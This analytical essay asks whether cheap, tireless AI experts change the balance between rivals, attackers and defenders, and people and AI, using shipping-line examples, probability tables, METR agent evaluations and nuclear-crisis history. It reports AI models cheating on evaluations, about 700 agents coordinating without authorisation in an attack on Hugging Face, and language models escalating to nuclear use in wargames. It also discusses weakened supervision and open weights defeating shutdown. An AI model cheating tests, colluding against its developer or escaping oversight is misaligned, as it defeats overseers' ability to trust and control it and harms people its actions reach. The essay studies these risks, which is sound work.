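The critique is much less reassuring for a rival firm than for humanity as a whole. A shipping line doesn't need 300 million strategists to outwork a competitor that employs twenty. Many useful tasks also take much less time than an agent's working day. One company charges $8 for a forecast, so a million forecasts would cost $8 million, which a large shipping line could afford.

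Karnofsky's expectation that AI research would speed itself up has some support from Anthropic, which gave METR eleven weeks to examine its internal data. The scores of Anthropic's models on a general capability index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI. But Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that number from the public version, and the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. Employees with access to the best internal model said it made them about twelve times as productive. If both figures are right, twelve times the output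 per person produced about twice the progress. Part of the gap may be exaggeration, since the poll was informal, but extra workers also have to share the same computers for their experiments.

### A race to find the weakness

To see how persistence and numbers work together, suppose that one line's cargo-release system has a weakness that would let thieves collect other people's containers. The thieves find weaknesses at a rate of a per day, and the line's security office repairs them at a rate of d per day. If both rates stay constant and the two sides work independently, the thieves get there first with probability

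a / (a + d).

If a is 0.01, a thief working alone would need a hundred days on average, and if d is 0.02, a repair takes fifty. The thief then wins the race 33% of the time. Ten thieves searching in parallel raise a to 0.1 and win 83% of the time. If the security office also becomes ten times faster, their chance returns to 33%.

| Thieves | Average time to repair | Thieves first to one weakness | Thieves first to at least one of ten |
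|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 days | 33% | 98% |
| 10 | 50 days | 83% | Almost 100% |
| 10 | 5 days | 33% | 98% |
| 1 | 5 days | 5% | 39% |

The formula assumes that the thieves never give up. If they stop after T days, their chance falls to

[a / (a + d)] × [1 − e^(−(a + d)T)].

A lone thief facing the slower security office succeeds 9% of the time if he loses interest after ten days, and 20% if he lasts a month. If he never gives up, this rises only to 33%, because the line usually repairs the weakness before he can exploit it. Patience helps much more when the line keeps changing its software, because the changes create new weaknesses. Although this patient thief fails to exploit two out of three weaknesses, he has a 98% chance of exploiting at least one of the first ten.

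Ten copies of an AI system may find little more than one copy would if they share blind spots and look in the same places. The rate of discovery may also fall as the obvious places run out.

The assumption that the security office becomes ten times faster is also optimistic, even if its tools are as good as the thieves'. Suppose the office spends ten of the fifty days diagnosing the fault and forty testing the repair and getting managers to approve it. An AI system that diagnoses ten times faster saves nine days, and ten thieves still win about 80% of the time. To benefit fully from faster analysis, the line would have to change how it approves repairs, which is the sort of change Betts had in mind when he wrote about large organisations' procedures.

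### Many small bets

An advantage too small to notice in one decision can become very large over thousands. Someone who wins 51% of even-money bets and stakes 2% of his wealth each time multiplies that wealth by 1.02 after a win and by 0.98 after a loss. After N bets, it has typically grown by a factor of

(1.02^0.51 × 0.98^0.49)^N,

which is very close to e^(0.0002N).

| Bets | Typical result at 51% | Chance of having lost money | Typical result at 50% |
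|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Up 2% | 46% | Down 2% |
| 10,000 | About sevenfold | 16% | Down 86% |

After a hundred bets, skill is hard to distinguish from luck. After ten thousand, the skilled bettor has usually made a fortune, while someone just one percentage point less accurate has usually lost most of his money. Betting more often therefore hurts a bettor who wrongly believes he has an advantage. The size of the stake also matters, because at these odds staking 2% of one's money on each bet gives the fastest long-run growth, while staking 4% typically gives none.

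A person who finds two such bets a week needs almost a century to place ten thousand of them, while an AI system that finds two hundred a week needs about a year. In this example, the two are equally skilled but get very different results.

Real markets limit these gains. The bettor's average profit is only two cents per dollar staked, so a 2% fee would eliminate it. Large bets also move the price against him, and his gains stop compounding when he can't find people to take the other side of larger bets. If he can bet at most $5,000 before the price corrects, he makes about $100 per bet however rich he becomes, so ten thousand bets earn him about $1 million instead of multiplying his wealth by seven.

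Theo Summer, the Preseen developer who turned $35 into $1.94 million on the prediction market Kalshi, did far better than this bettor. According to the Hindustan Times, his was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. He multiplied his money by about 55,000. A bettor who won 51% of the time and staked 2% of his money on each bet would need about 55,000 bets to do that, or more than 250 a day for seven months, so Summer must have had a much larger advantage or staked a much larger share of his money. Luck can also produce results of this size. If a million people each started with $35 and bet everything on each of sixteen coin tosses, about fifteen of them would finish with $2.3 million. Summer may not have been just lucky, but we can't tell how much he owed to his AI from one account picked for its success.

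FutureSearch's 6% gain on the same market is probably a better guide to what a careful firm can expect, though it covers only a few months. Such gains may not last. In October, Hürriyet Daily News quoted Summer's co-founder, Veniamin Veselovsky, as expecting AI systems to dominate the prediction markets soon. If most of the money on both sides then comes from similar AI systems, a firm's advantage over its average opponent will shrink, and placing more bets will mainly add to its fees.

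### How long agents can work

Both the race and the betting example assume an AI system that keeps working competently for as long as its owner likes. METR's time horizons are the most widely cited evidence on whether agents can do this. METR pays skilled professionals to complete software tasks, records how long they take, and gives AI agents the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. It measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, so a horizon of eight hours doesn't mean that an agent can run for eight hours.

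*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces the rise from 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, to 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's confidence interval for the 12-hour figure runs from 5 to 66 hours. It is this wide because the tests had begun to lack tasks hard enough for strong models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the suite that METR (2026) introduced in January take a person eight hours or more. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

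*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), a November update by Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and colleagues at METR, extends the tests. The new suite includes much longer tasks, and progress remains exponential, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The models did worse where the work required judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

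Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for a long campaign, as Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. Claude Mythos Preview, the model that reached the 16-hour limit in May, has an 80% horizon of only about 4 hours, according to Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Cutting the task length to a quarter therefore raises the odds of success from even to 4 to 1. If the odds kept quadrupling each time the length was quartered, 99% reliability would require tasks of under ten minutes. This is an extrapolation, and METR says it would need many more tasks to measure the 99% figure accurately.

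Suppose a campaign has ten stages, each with an 80% chance of success. If every stage has to succeed on the first try, the campaign succeeds 11% of the time. If someone can spot a failed stage at once and let the agent try up to three times, each stage succeeds 99% of the time and the campaign succeeds 92% of the time. Persistence therefore helps a lot when failures are visible. In an unverifiable domain, nobody notices when stage three fails, so the agent doesn't retry it and builds the later stages on the faulty result.

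Even the 92% figure depends on each new attempt having an independent chance of success, and METR found that this is often not the case. On tasks about as long as its time horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, which are the only tasks where trying again helps.

A persistent agent may also find a way to pass the test without doing the task. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had previously tested with the same setup. The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts. Similarly, an agent asked to keep a customer happy for five years may produce excellent satisfaction scores throughout and still lose the customer.

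Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph*, citing METR's own list of limitations, that none of METR's original tasks involved competing or cooperating with other agents and very few punished mistakes. The time horizons are therefore weak evidence about war or business rivalry, where opponents try to make long plans fail.

Evidence from real work suggests that agents are useful but need frequent help. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Some of the improvement may reflect which tasks researchers chose to delegate. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and only 25% for writing the software that serves models to users. Monitoring tires people quickly, so agents' persistence probably already helps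 there, but persistence does not make up for a lack of skill in writing serving software. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

Naam uses data of this kind to argue that the famous charts are misleading. He calculates that, at 80% reliability, agents could handle research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI, compared with hours on METR's tests. Part of the gap arises because a specialist who knows the code may finish in one hour what takes METR's outsiders several, so the same task counts as shorter inside a company. The rest presumably comes from vague instructions and other complications that a tidy test leaves out. Naam's figures are probably the better guide for a shipping line deciding how long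 to leave an agent alone with a customer, since the line's work is at least as messy as software research.

Agents can work for longer than these figures suggest, though they don't always achieve much. Anthropic said in late 2025 that Claude could work alone for more than thirty hours, long enough to build an office chat application. Obsolete's *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”* compares today's models to a consultant whom a client can hire only once. Each consultant can read what previous ones wrote and do a limited amount of work before a new one takes over. A six-year campaign for a berth would need thousands of these consultants, with several handovers a day, and anything one failed to write down would be lost to the next. Human organisations also lose knowledge when staff leave, but much less often.

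A bigger budget doesn't yet guarantee that an AI agent will keep making progress either, and its persistence is of limited use once it has run out of ideas. METR compared how much AI agents and people have to spend to speed up the training of a small language model. The task came from a public contest in which volunteers had already cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR looked for the budget at which both would achieve the same improvement. Agents are better value below that budget, and people are better value above it. For six AI models, the estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300, although each model could spend up to $10,000. The agents found some cheap improvements and then made little progress, while people kept finding new ones at about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The cost of the human work is very uncertain,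 and newer models may do better.

### Supervision and coordination

People can run many agents at once, and two thirds of OpenAI's researchers had four or more working at the same time during busy periods in October. The need for human help limits how many agents a person can run. If each agent requires six minutes of a person's attention per hour, one person can supervise ten, and an eleventh adds nothing unless the supervisor starts skipping checks. Competing businesses may be strongly tempted to skip them. A company that reviews every decision can run only as many agents as its staff can follow. A less careful rival can run more by accepting more errors, and may do better where errors do little harm.

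If agents need less supervision, whether they coordinate with each other matters more, as Karnofsky's argument implies. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR later reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages without authorisation and that some 700 had joined the attack. The incident shows that large groups of agents can cooperate in ways their developer did not intend. It is weaker evidence for Karnofsky's scenario, which requires AI systems from rival companies to cooperate against people in general. These agents all belonged to one developer, and about 500 did not join the attack.

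Karnofsky expects warning signs before anything worse happens, but he doubts that they would be enough. He notes that in civil wars and revolutions, people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance to succeed together. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that after the July incident, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning while it strengthened security, testing and monitoring. Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into the company. After this and other hacking incidents, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown across the industry. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. OpenAI also put more people to work on safety, but its use of agents kept growing, and the median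 researcher's usage was 62% higher in October than in September.

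## Who gains when expert-level judgement becomes cheap

Cheap, tireless AI experts change the balance of power between two shipping lines only if one line can make more use of them than the other. The sceptic's best reply is therefore that everybody will have them. If both lines can hire the same AI strategists at the same price, both can make more attempts, persist for longer and run more copies, so neither gains on the other.

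This reply works well when the rivals start roughly equal and can spend roughly the same on AI. When they start unequal, the result depends on how much AI adds to each side. Suppose a large line has twenty analysts and a small line has one, all equally skilled, and the lines compete for a contract under Tullock's formula with m = 1.

| What AI adds | Large line's effort | Small line's effort | Large line's chance of winning |
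|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 1 | 95% |
| Each analyst does ten times as much work | 200 | 10 | 95% |
| Each line gets 20 AI analysts per human analyst | 420 | 21 | 95% |
| Each line gets 20 AI analysts in total | 40 | 21 | 66% |
| Only the large line gets 20 AI analysts | 40 | 1 | 98% |

The small line catches up only if both lines get the same absolute amount of help, which is likely when there is a limit to how much analysis is useful. If a bid raises only a hundred questions worth asking, both lines can pay an AI system $8 to answer each one, and the large line gains nothing by spending more. But if every further hour of computing improves the bid, the large line will use its extra money to buy more hours.

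Cheap expert-level judgement most helps those who had no experts. A shipping line with three ships has probably never paid $10,000 for a forecast, and a small country's foreign ministry may have nobody who follows events in most of the world. But thieves who forge cargo-release papers also had trouble hiring experts, partly because most experts would refuse the work. An AI system that narrows the gap between large and small shipping lines may also narrow the gap between thieves and security offices, which neither large nor small lines want.

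### Who gets the best systems, and when

The earliest buyers of AI forecasts already had plenty of experts. Veniamin Veselovsky of Preseen told Hürriyet Daily News that hedge funds are normally the first to buy, because they act quickly when they see a chance to make money. He also expects small investors who can't afford AI tools to lose the chance to profit from prediction markets. Veselovsky sells forecasts, so he has a reason to mention hedge funds among his customers, but his account is plausible.

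A company with a very good forecasting system may also prefer to use its forecasts before selling them. Astral Codex Ten reports that FutureSearch claims to be beating the stock market by 25%, but notes that this could be luck. If a forecast is worth thousands of dollars to a trader and the public pays $8 for it, the company has reason to trade first. The public then gets an equally accurate forecast, but only after the price has moved.

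The delay is easier to measure for AI models themselves. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while closed models are available only through their developers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap on Epoch's index of general capability was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

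*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by the UK's AI Security Institute, found that the best open-weight models performed about as well at computer attacks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put a newer open-weight model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on a different cyber index. The tests differ, so this doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

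A delay of a few months matters more when an opportunity is short-lived. A shipping line ordering vessels for delivery in three years loses little by consulting a model that is a few months old, but a trader using the same model may find that every mispriced contract is already gone.

A delay of only months can also mean a large difference in ability. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a closed model from February on AISI's shorter tasks. But in April, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will make similar jumps. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder reports that a joint British and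 American test of a stronger open-weight model, Kimi K3, again found a wide gap on the hardest tasks.

Someone who doesn't need the newest model can save a lot of money. AISI compared pairs of models on the cost of tasks that both solved every time. In one pair, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents, so an attacker could pay for about 45 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude. This narrows the gap between attackers with small and large budgets, but only for tasks that the cheaper model can do.

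Computing power may become harder to get, even for those who can use the best models. In Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimate that the world's capacity to run AI models is growing three to four times a year, while demand is growing about ten times. If both estimates are right, demand is outgrowing supply by a factor of about three each year, so suppliers will have to raise prices or ration access. The comparison is rough, and Epoch presents it as the authors' own view. But two rivals who are charged the same prices will not get the same amount of analysis if one has already reserved computing capacity.

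Private data remains an advantage even when competitors use the same AI model. A large company knows which customers pay late, which threaten to leave every year and which actually leave. It can give those records to its AI system, while a new competitor has to guess.

Developers also restrict access on purpose. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release Mythos Preview to the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) instead offered it to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than forty other organisations that maintain important software. In October, Anthropic opened a broader programme through which security professionals can apply for three levels of access.

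This restriction probably helps defenders against attackers, since most of the partners want to protect their systems and a thief is unlikely to pass the checks. But it also gives large, established firms an advantage over small ones. A small shipping line benefits when Microsoft repairs Windows, but it can't use the model on its own cargo-release system. Anthropic, a leading supplier, also says that the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI, so the sceptic can't rely on states having equal access.

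### When attackers and defenders both do more

Even equal access to expert-level judgement can change the balance between attackers and defenders. In Tullock's formula, if both sides increase their effort in the same proportion, their chances of winning stay the same, because only the ratio of their efforts matters. But *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that in many real conflicts, such increases favour the attacker at first and the defender later.

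Their simplest example concerns zero days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. A program has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random. Any flaw the attacker finds has a D/N chance of being among those the defender has found too, so the attacker can expect to hold

A × (1 − D/N)

zero days. With 100 flaws in the program and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

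| Flaws each side finds | Zero days the attacker can expect to hold |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 25 | 19 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When both sides find few flaws, they mostly find different ones, so the attacker can use nearly all of the flaws it finds. Once both sides have found more than half of the flaws, their findings increasingly overlap and the attacker's advantage shrinks.

The shift towards defence may come very late if an attacker needs only one zero day. When each side has found 99 of the 100 flaws, the attacker has a zero day 99% of the time, because the two sides rarely miss the same flaw. Attacks that need several zero days are easier to stop. The Stuxnet attack on Iran's Natanz nuclear facility used four in Windows. When each side has found 97 of the 100 flaws, the attacker has at most three, too few for an attack that needs four.

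Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions. A small army can't hold a long border, so an invader concentrates his troops where the line is thin. If both armies grow, the defender eventually has enough soldiers everywhere, and the invader can't gain by adding more troops at one point because they would get in one another's way. The pattern also requires defence to be easier than attack at any single point. A traditional rule of thumb is that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength where he tries to break through.

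The argument holds only if the number of places to attack is limited, so that the defender can eventually cover them all. Missile defence probably does not meet this condition. Suppose an interceptor destroys its target 70% of the time, and a missile that gets through hits the ship half the time. Ten missiles against ten interceptors produce 1.5 hits on average, and a hundred against a hundred produce 15. Growth on both sides favours the attacker at every scale, because each new missile is a new threat and the interceptors keep missing the same share.

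Garfinkel and Dafoe leave phishing for others to study, but it looks more like missile attacks than like software flaws. A filter that blocks 97% of fraudulent emails lets through three if attackers send a hundred and 300 if they send ten thousand. Business strategy also differs from software because it has no fixed list of weak points. One shipping line can hurt another by cutting prices, hiring away its captains or buying the terminal it depends on, and the victim can't guard against every possibility. The hope that defence wins in the end is therefore strongest for software and should not be extended to rivalry in general.

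Software defenders may benefit sooner if they and attackers use AI models that tend to find the same flaws, because the defender is then more likely to know about each flaw the attacker finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this kind of overlap favours defence, which is why they call the short-term effect of automated searching ambiguous. Language models share many errors on exam and forecasting questions, so they may well share discoveries too, but that needs a separate test.

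### Finding flaws and repairing them

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a flaw stops being useful to the attacker as soon as the defender finds it. In practice, someone has to repair it, and the users have to install the repair. Suppose that the defender repairs only a share r of the flaws he finds. If both sides find x flaws, the attacker can then expect to hold

x × (1 − rx/N)

usable ones. This number is highest when x = N/(2r). If r is less than a half, that point lies beyond N, which means that more searching by both sides helps the attacker all the way, even after they have found every flaw. The defender has to repair more than half of what he finds before the balance can turn in his favour.

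AI has made finding flaws much easier. Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Anthropic and about fifty partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in roughly a month with Mythos Preview. Several partners said they were finding them more than ten times as fast as before. Anthropic now sees checking, reporting and repairing the flaws as the bottleneck.

Anthropic also searches for vulnerabilities in open-source software, which anyone can use for free and volunteers often maintain. Coopersmith (2026) copied the May figures to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated them.

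| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to have a repair | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported flaws without a known repair | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a repair doubled, but the backlog of unrepaired flaws tripled. Over the same period, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and released about three repairs a day. At a repair rate of 12%, an attacker who finds 90 out of 100 flaws can use about 80 of them, compared with 9 if the defender repairs every flaw he finds. The backlog includes only flaws that Anthropic has reported. In November, Anthropic had listed 37,966 possible flaws, and outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those they reviewed.

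These numbers probably make the situation look worse than it is. Many of the flaws are minor, some reports were sent without an independent check, and maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it. They have also had little time to act on recent reports. The final share repaired will be higher than 12%, though nobody knows whether it will pass 50%.

The security expert Bruce Schneier is more suspicious. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) welcomed the discoveries but found it strange that almost none of the flaws had a fix, and he objected to Anthropic's refusal to release details. Anthropic has a reason for some secrecy, because publishing an unfixed flaw would tell attackers how to use it. It does publish a digital fingerprint of each finding so that outsiders can later check that the details haven't changed, but the fingerprints don't help anyone judge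 today how serious the backlog is.

Organisations that repair their own software do much better. According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using another of Anthropic's models on their own code repaired more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, over three times as many as open-source maintainers had repaired by November. A company can order its employees to fix a flaw, but volunteer maintainers have jobs and other interests, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Equal access to flaw-finding AI therefore mainly benefits defenders who can pay people to fix what it finds.

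Repair also takes time after a maintainer accepts the report. In May, Anthropic reported that serious flaws took two weeks to repair on average, which presumably leaves out flaws that nobody had repaired yet. Users then have to install the new version. Researchers conventionally wait about 45 days after a repair appears before publishing the details, to give users time to update. Anthropic warns that many users may not have installed a released repair, but gives no figure for how long they take. Meanwhile, an attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what the flaw was.

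Restricting the strongest models is supposed to give defenders time to do all this. AISI calls the months before open-weight models catch up a short window for preparation. The backlog in open-source software grew between May and November, a period about as long as the lag AISI measured, so defenders of open-source software, at least, are not preparing fast enough.

The number of flaws isn't fixed either. New code brings new flaws, and better models find flaws in old code that had seemed safe. Mozilla found over ten times as many flaws in Firefox with Mythos Preview as it had two versions earlier with another Anthropic model. Mythos Preview also found a flaw that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system famous for its security. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defence to win in the long run if defenders can find and remove most flaws faster than programmers introduce them. Cheap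 AI makes that easier for Firefox than for a library that one volunteer maintains.

### The same advice in different hands

Unequal results can also come from users' own judgement. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, tested this with 640 small business owners in Kenya. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* describes the trial, which ran from May to November 2023. The researchers gave half of the owners, chosen at random, a GPT-4 business adviser that answered questions over WhatsApp. The businesses included food sellers, farms and car washes, and 80% of the owners had never used a generative AI tool.

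The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable effect on average revenue or profit. But owners whose businesses had been doing badly before the trial did nearly 10% worse with the adviser, while those whose businesses had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. Suppose a business earning $200 a month gains 15% and one earning $100 loses 10%. They then earn $230 and $90, so the stronger business goes from earning twice as much as the weaker one to earning more than two and a half times as much.

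The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, so the difference seems to have come from which suggestions they put into practice. This is the same problem as having ten strategies and no way to choose, except that an expensive bad choice can also do harm. Cheap advice makes the ability to choose among suggestions more valuable, and people who were already successful may have more of that ability.

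The trial is early evidence from one country, using a model that is now old. The estimated gain for strong performers is uncertain, and a comparison of subgroups is less reliable than a comparison of everyone in the trial. A better adviser might shrink or reverse the gap by asking about the business first and offering one suitable suggestion instead of several. But the result is still a problem for the sceptic, because everyone in the treated group had equal access to the same adviser at the same time, and the stronger businesses still appear to have increased their lead.

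### People and AI systems

Of the three balances of power, equal access best protects the balance between similar rivals, such as two large shipping lines with similar budgets, data and managers. It is less protective of the balance between a small line and a large one. Equal access can shift the balance between attackers and defenders either way, depending on whether defenders can cover every weak point and repair what they find.

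Equal access to AI systems among people does not determine the balance between people and those systems, which depends partly on who makes the decisions. The Kenyan trial suggests why people might give decisions up. If weak performers lose money because they choose badly among an AI system's suggestions, the obvious remedy is to let the system choose. A shipping line that does this may catch up with its rival, and the rival may then do the same to stay ahead.

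Suppose the two lines, the port authority and their insurers all come to rely on the same model. No company has an advantage over another, but a consistent bias in the model, or an aim its developer did not intend, would push all their decisions in the same direction. Competition would not correct this, because every rival would have the same problem. Using several models would help only to the extent that their errors and aims differed.

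Wider access can make AI systems harder for people to control. With a closed model, the developer can monitor how customers use it, ban some of them and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. AISI points out that once a developer releases the weights, nobody can recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards and run the model unmonitored. Releasing the weights is the surest way to stop one company from deciding who may use a powerful AI system, but it also takes away the company's ability to switch the system off.

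## Losses that cannot be undone

Two equally skilled rivals stay level over many contests only if each can survive its losses. A shipping line that loses a carmaker's contract can bid for the next one. But if it borrows to buy twelve ships and the bank takes the fleet after freight rates collapse, it can no longer bid. Ruin is a loss that later successes cannot offset, because the loser cannot recover.

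Arguments about AI often conflate three claims about bad outcomes. The first is that a defender must succeed every time, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. This claim requires an opponent who makes many attempts, but it doesn't require that one success ruin the defender. A thief who steals one container from a shipping line after five hundred failures has succeeded, but the line has lost only one container.

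The second claim is that repeatedly taking a small chance of ruin ends in ruin, even without an opponent. A shipping line that skips fire inspections every year to save money will probably lose a ship eventually.

The third claim is that a small chance of an enormous loss can outweigh a likely small loss, even without an opponent or repetition. One chance in a thousand of losing $1 billion costs $1 million on average, twice as much as an even chance of losing $1 million.

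The claims also fail in different circumstances. Needing only one success is little advantage if that success does little damage. Repeated risks need not end in ruin if people reduce them quickly enough. Multiplying a loss by its probability is a poor guide to action if the probability is made up.

### When a small risk repeats

If the chance of a catastrophe is the same every year and the years are independent, the risk accumulates as it did for rare wars:

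| Yearly chance | Within 50 years | Within 100 years | Years until the risk passes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 22% | 39% | 139 |
| 1% | 40% | 63% | 69 |
| 2% | 64% | 87% | 35 |

Average results can hide the risk of a permanent loss. Suppose that a shipping line takes a gamble every year that bankrupts it 2% of the time and otherwise makes it 10% richer. Its wealth grows by 7.8% a year on average, so a board that cares only about averages should take the gamble every time. After fifty years the line has a 64% chance of having gone bankrupt. Its average wealth is still about 43 times the original amount, because the 36% of lines that survive are 117 times as rich. An investor with shares in hundreds of such lines might accept the gamble. The directors of a single line can't spread the risk that way, and neither can people who all live on one planet.

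The word "end" in the second claim is justified only if the yearly risk does not fall, or falls too slowly. If the risk starts at 1% and shrinks by a twentieth every year, the total chance of catastrophe never exceeds about 18%. A long future makes ruin very likely if people stop reducing the danger, or if new dangers arrive as fast as they remove the old ones, but it does not by itself make ruin certain.

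This matters for the sceptic because two rivals can stay evenly matched while both become less safe. Suppose both shipping lines install equally good AI strategists and borrow more heavily to act on the advice. Each keeps half the market, but the yearly chance of a slump that bankrupts both rises from 0.5% to 2%. Their chance of going under together within fifty years therefore rises from 22% to 64%. Until such a slump, the sceptic is right that neither line gains on the other, but that conclusion is only about market share, so a director can't use it to judge whether the company will exist in fifty years.

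The balance is in danger if the lines risk ruin separately rather than together. If each line has an independent 1% chance of going bankrupt each year, both survive for fifty years 37% of the time, and exactly one survives 48% of the time. So even when the lines are equally skilled, the most likely outcome is that luck leaves one of them with a monopoly.

### Whether human fallibility has been safe

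A sceptic could answer that fallible leaders have controlled nuclear weapons for decades, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. If human incompetence has been safe, equally incompetent AI might be safe too.

Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014) dispute the premise in *Too Close for Comfort*, a report from the London think tank Chatham House. They document thirteen cases in which nuclear weapons were nearly used. Aghlani (2015), one of the report's authors, dates these cases to between 1962 and 2002 in an article of the same title. Some began when a technical malfunction or a communication breakdown produced a false alarm. According to the Taipei Times (2014), the report concludes that individuals "saved the day" on several occasions, often by disobeying protocol.

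In October 1962, the Soviet Union secretly sent four submarines to the Atlantic. *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (Lewis and Aghlani, 2016) recounts that they arrived the week the US Navy began its blockade of Cuba, and that all four had authority to launch a nuclear attack independently of central command. Peace therefore depended on the judgement of four crews as well as two governments. In 1983, it depended for some minutes on Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet duty officer who correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false.

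Other scholars think these stories exaggerate the danger. Tertrais (2017) examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents in *“On the brink”—really?* He concluded that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge had been prudent, and that the incidents had not come very close to disaster. Gavin (2020) writes in *How Dangerous?* that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis. Bennett's *Historical Case Study* separates twelve cases in which leaders used nuclear weapons or may have considered it from thirteen close calls with accidental or unauthorised detonation. The distinction is useful because a president's caution protects against the first kind of danger much better than against a faulty switch.

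The historical record is only weak evidence of how close these cases came to nuclear use. If each of thirteen near-misses had a 20% chance of ending in nuclear use, there was only about a 5% chance that none of them would, so the record is evidence against a risk that high. But if each had a 5% chance, there was still about an even chance of escaping all thirteen, so we can't tell from the outcome whether the danger was moderate or negligible.

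Neither side of this dispute supports the sceptic's case. If luck explains the outcome, human incompetence has not been safe, and replacing people with equally fallible machines would continue a dangerous gamble. If prudence explains it, the protection came from leaders' caution, not their skill. A president can forecast his rival's actions badly and still refuse to launch, while an AI system with the same forecasting skill could be much more willing to take the risk, or much less.

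### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how language models behave in such a crisis. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

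On every turn, both models assessed the situation and forecast what the opponent would do. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Neither model could see the other's choice before making its own. The thirty possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

Tactical nuclear weapons, which armies would use on or near the battlefield, went off in 95% of the games. At least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76% of the games, and three games reached full strategic war. The models never chose any of the eight options for giving way, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. When one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

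GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time in open-ended games and never beat another model, but when games had a deadline it used them every time and won 75% of its games. In one of these, Claude was far ahead with one turn left. It interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakening resolve and predicted a nuclear demonstration at most. GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic strike and won. Claude's forecasts had been fairly accurate until GPT-5.2 was about to lose anyway, when an accurate forecast would have been most useful.

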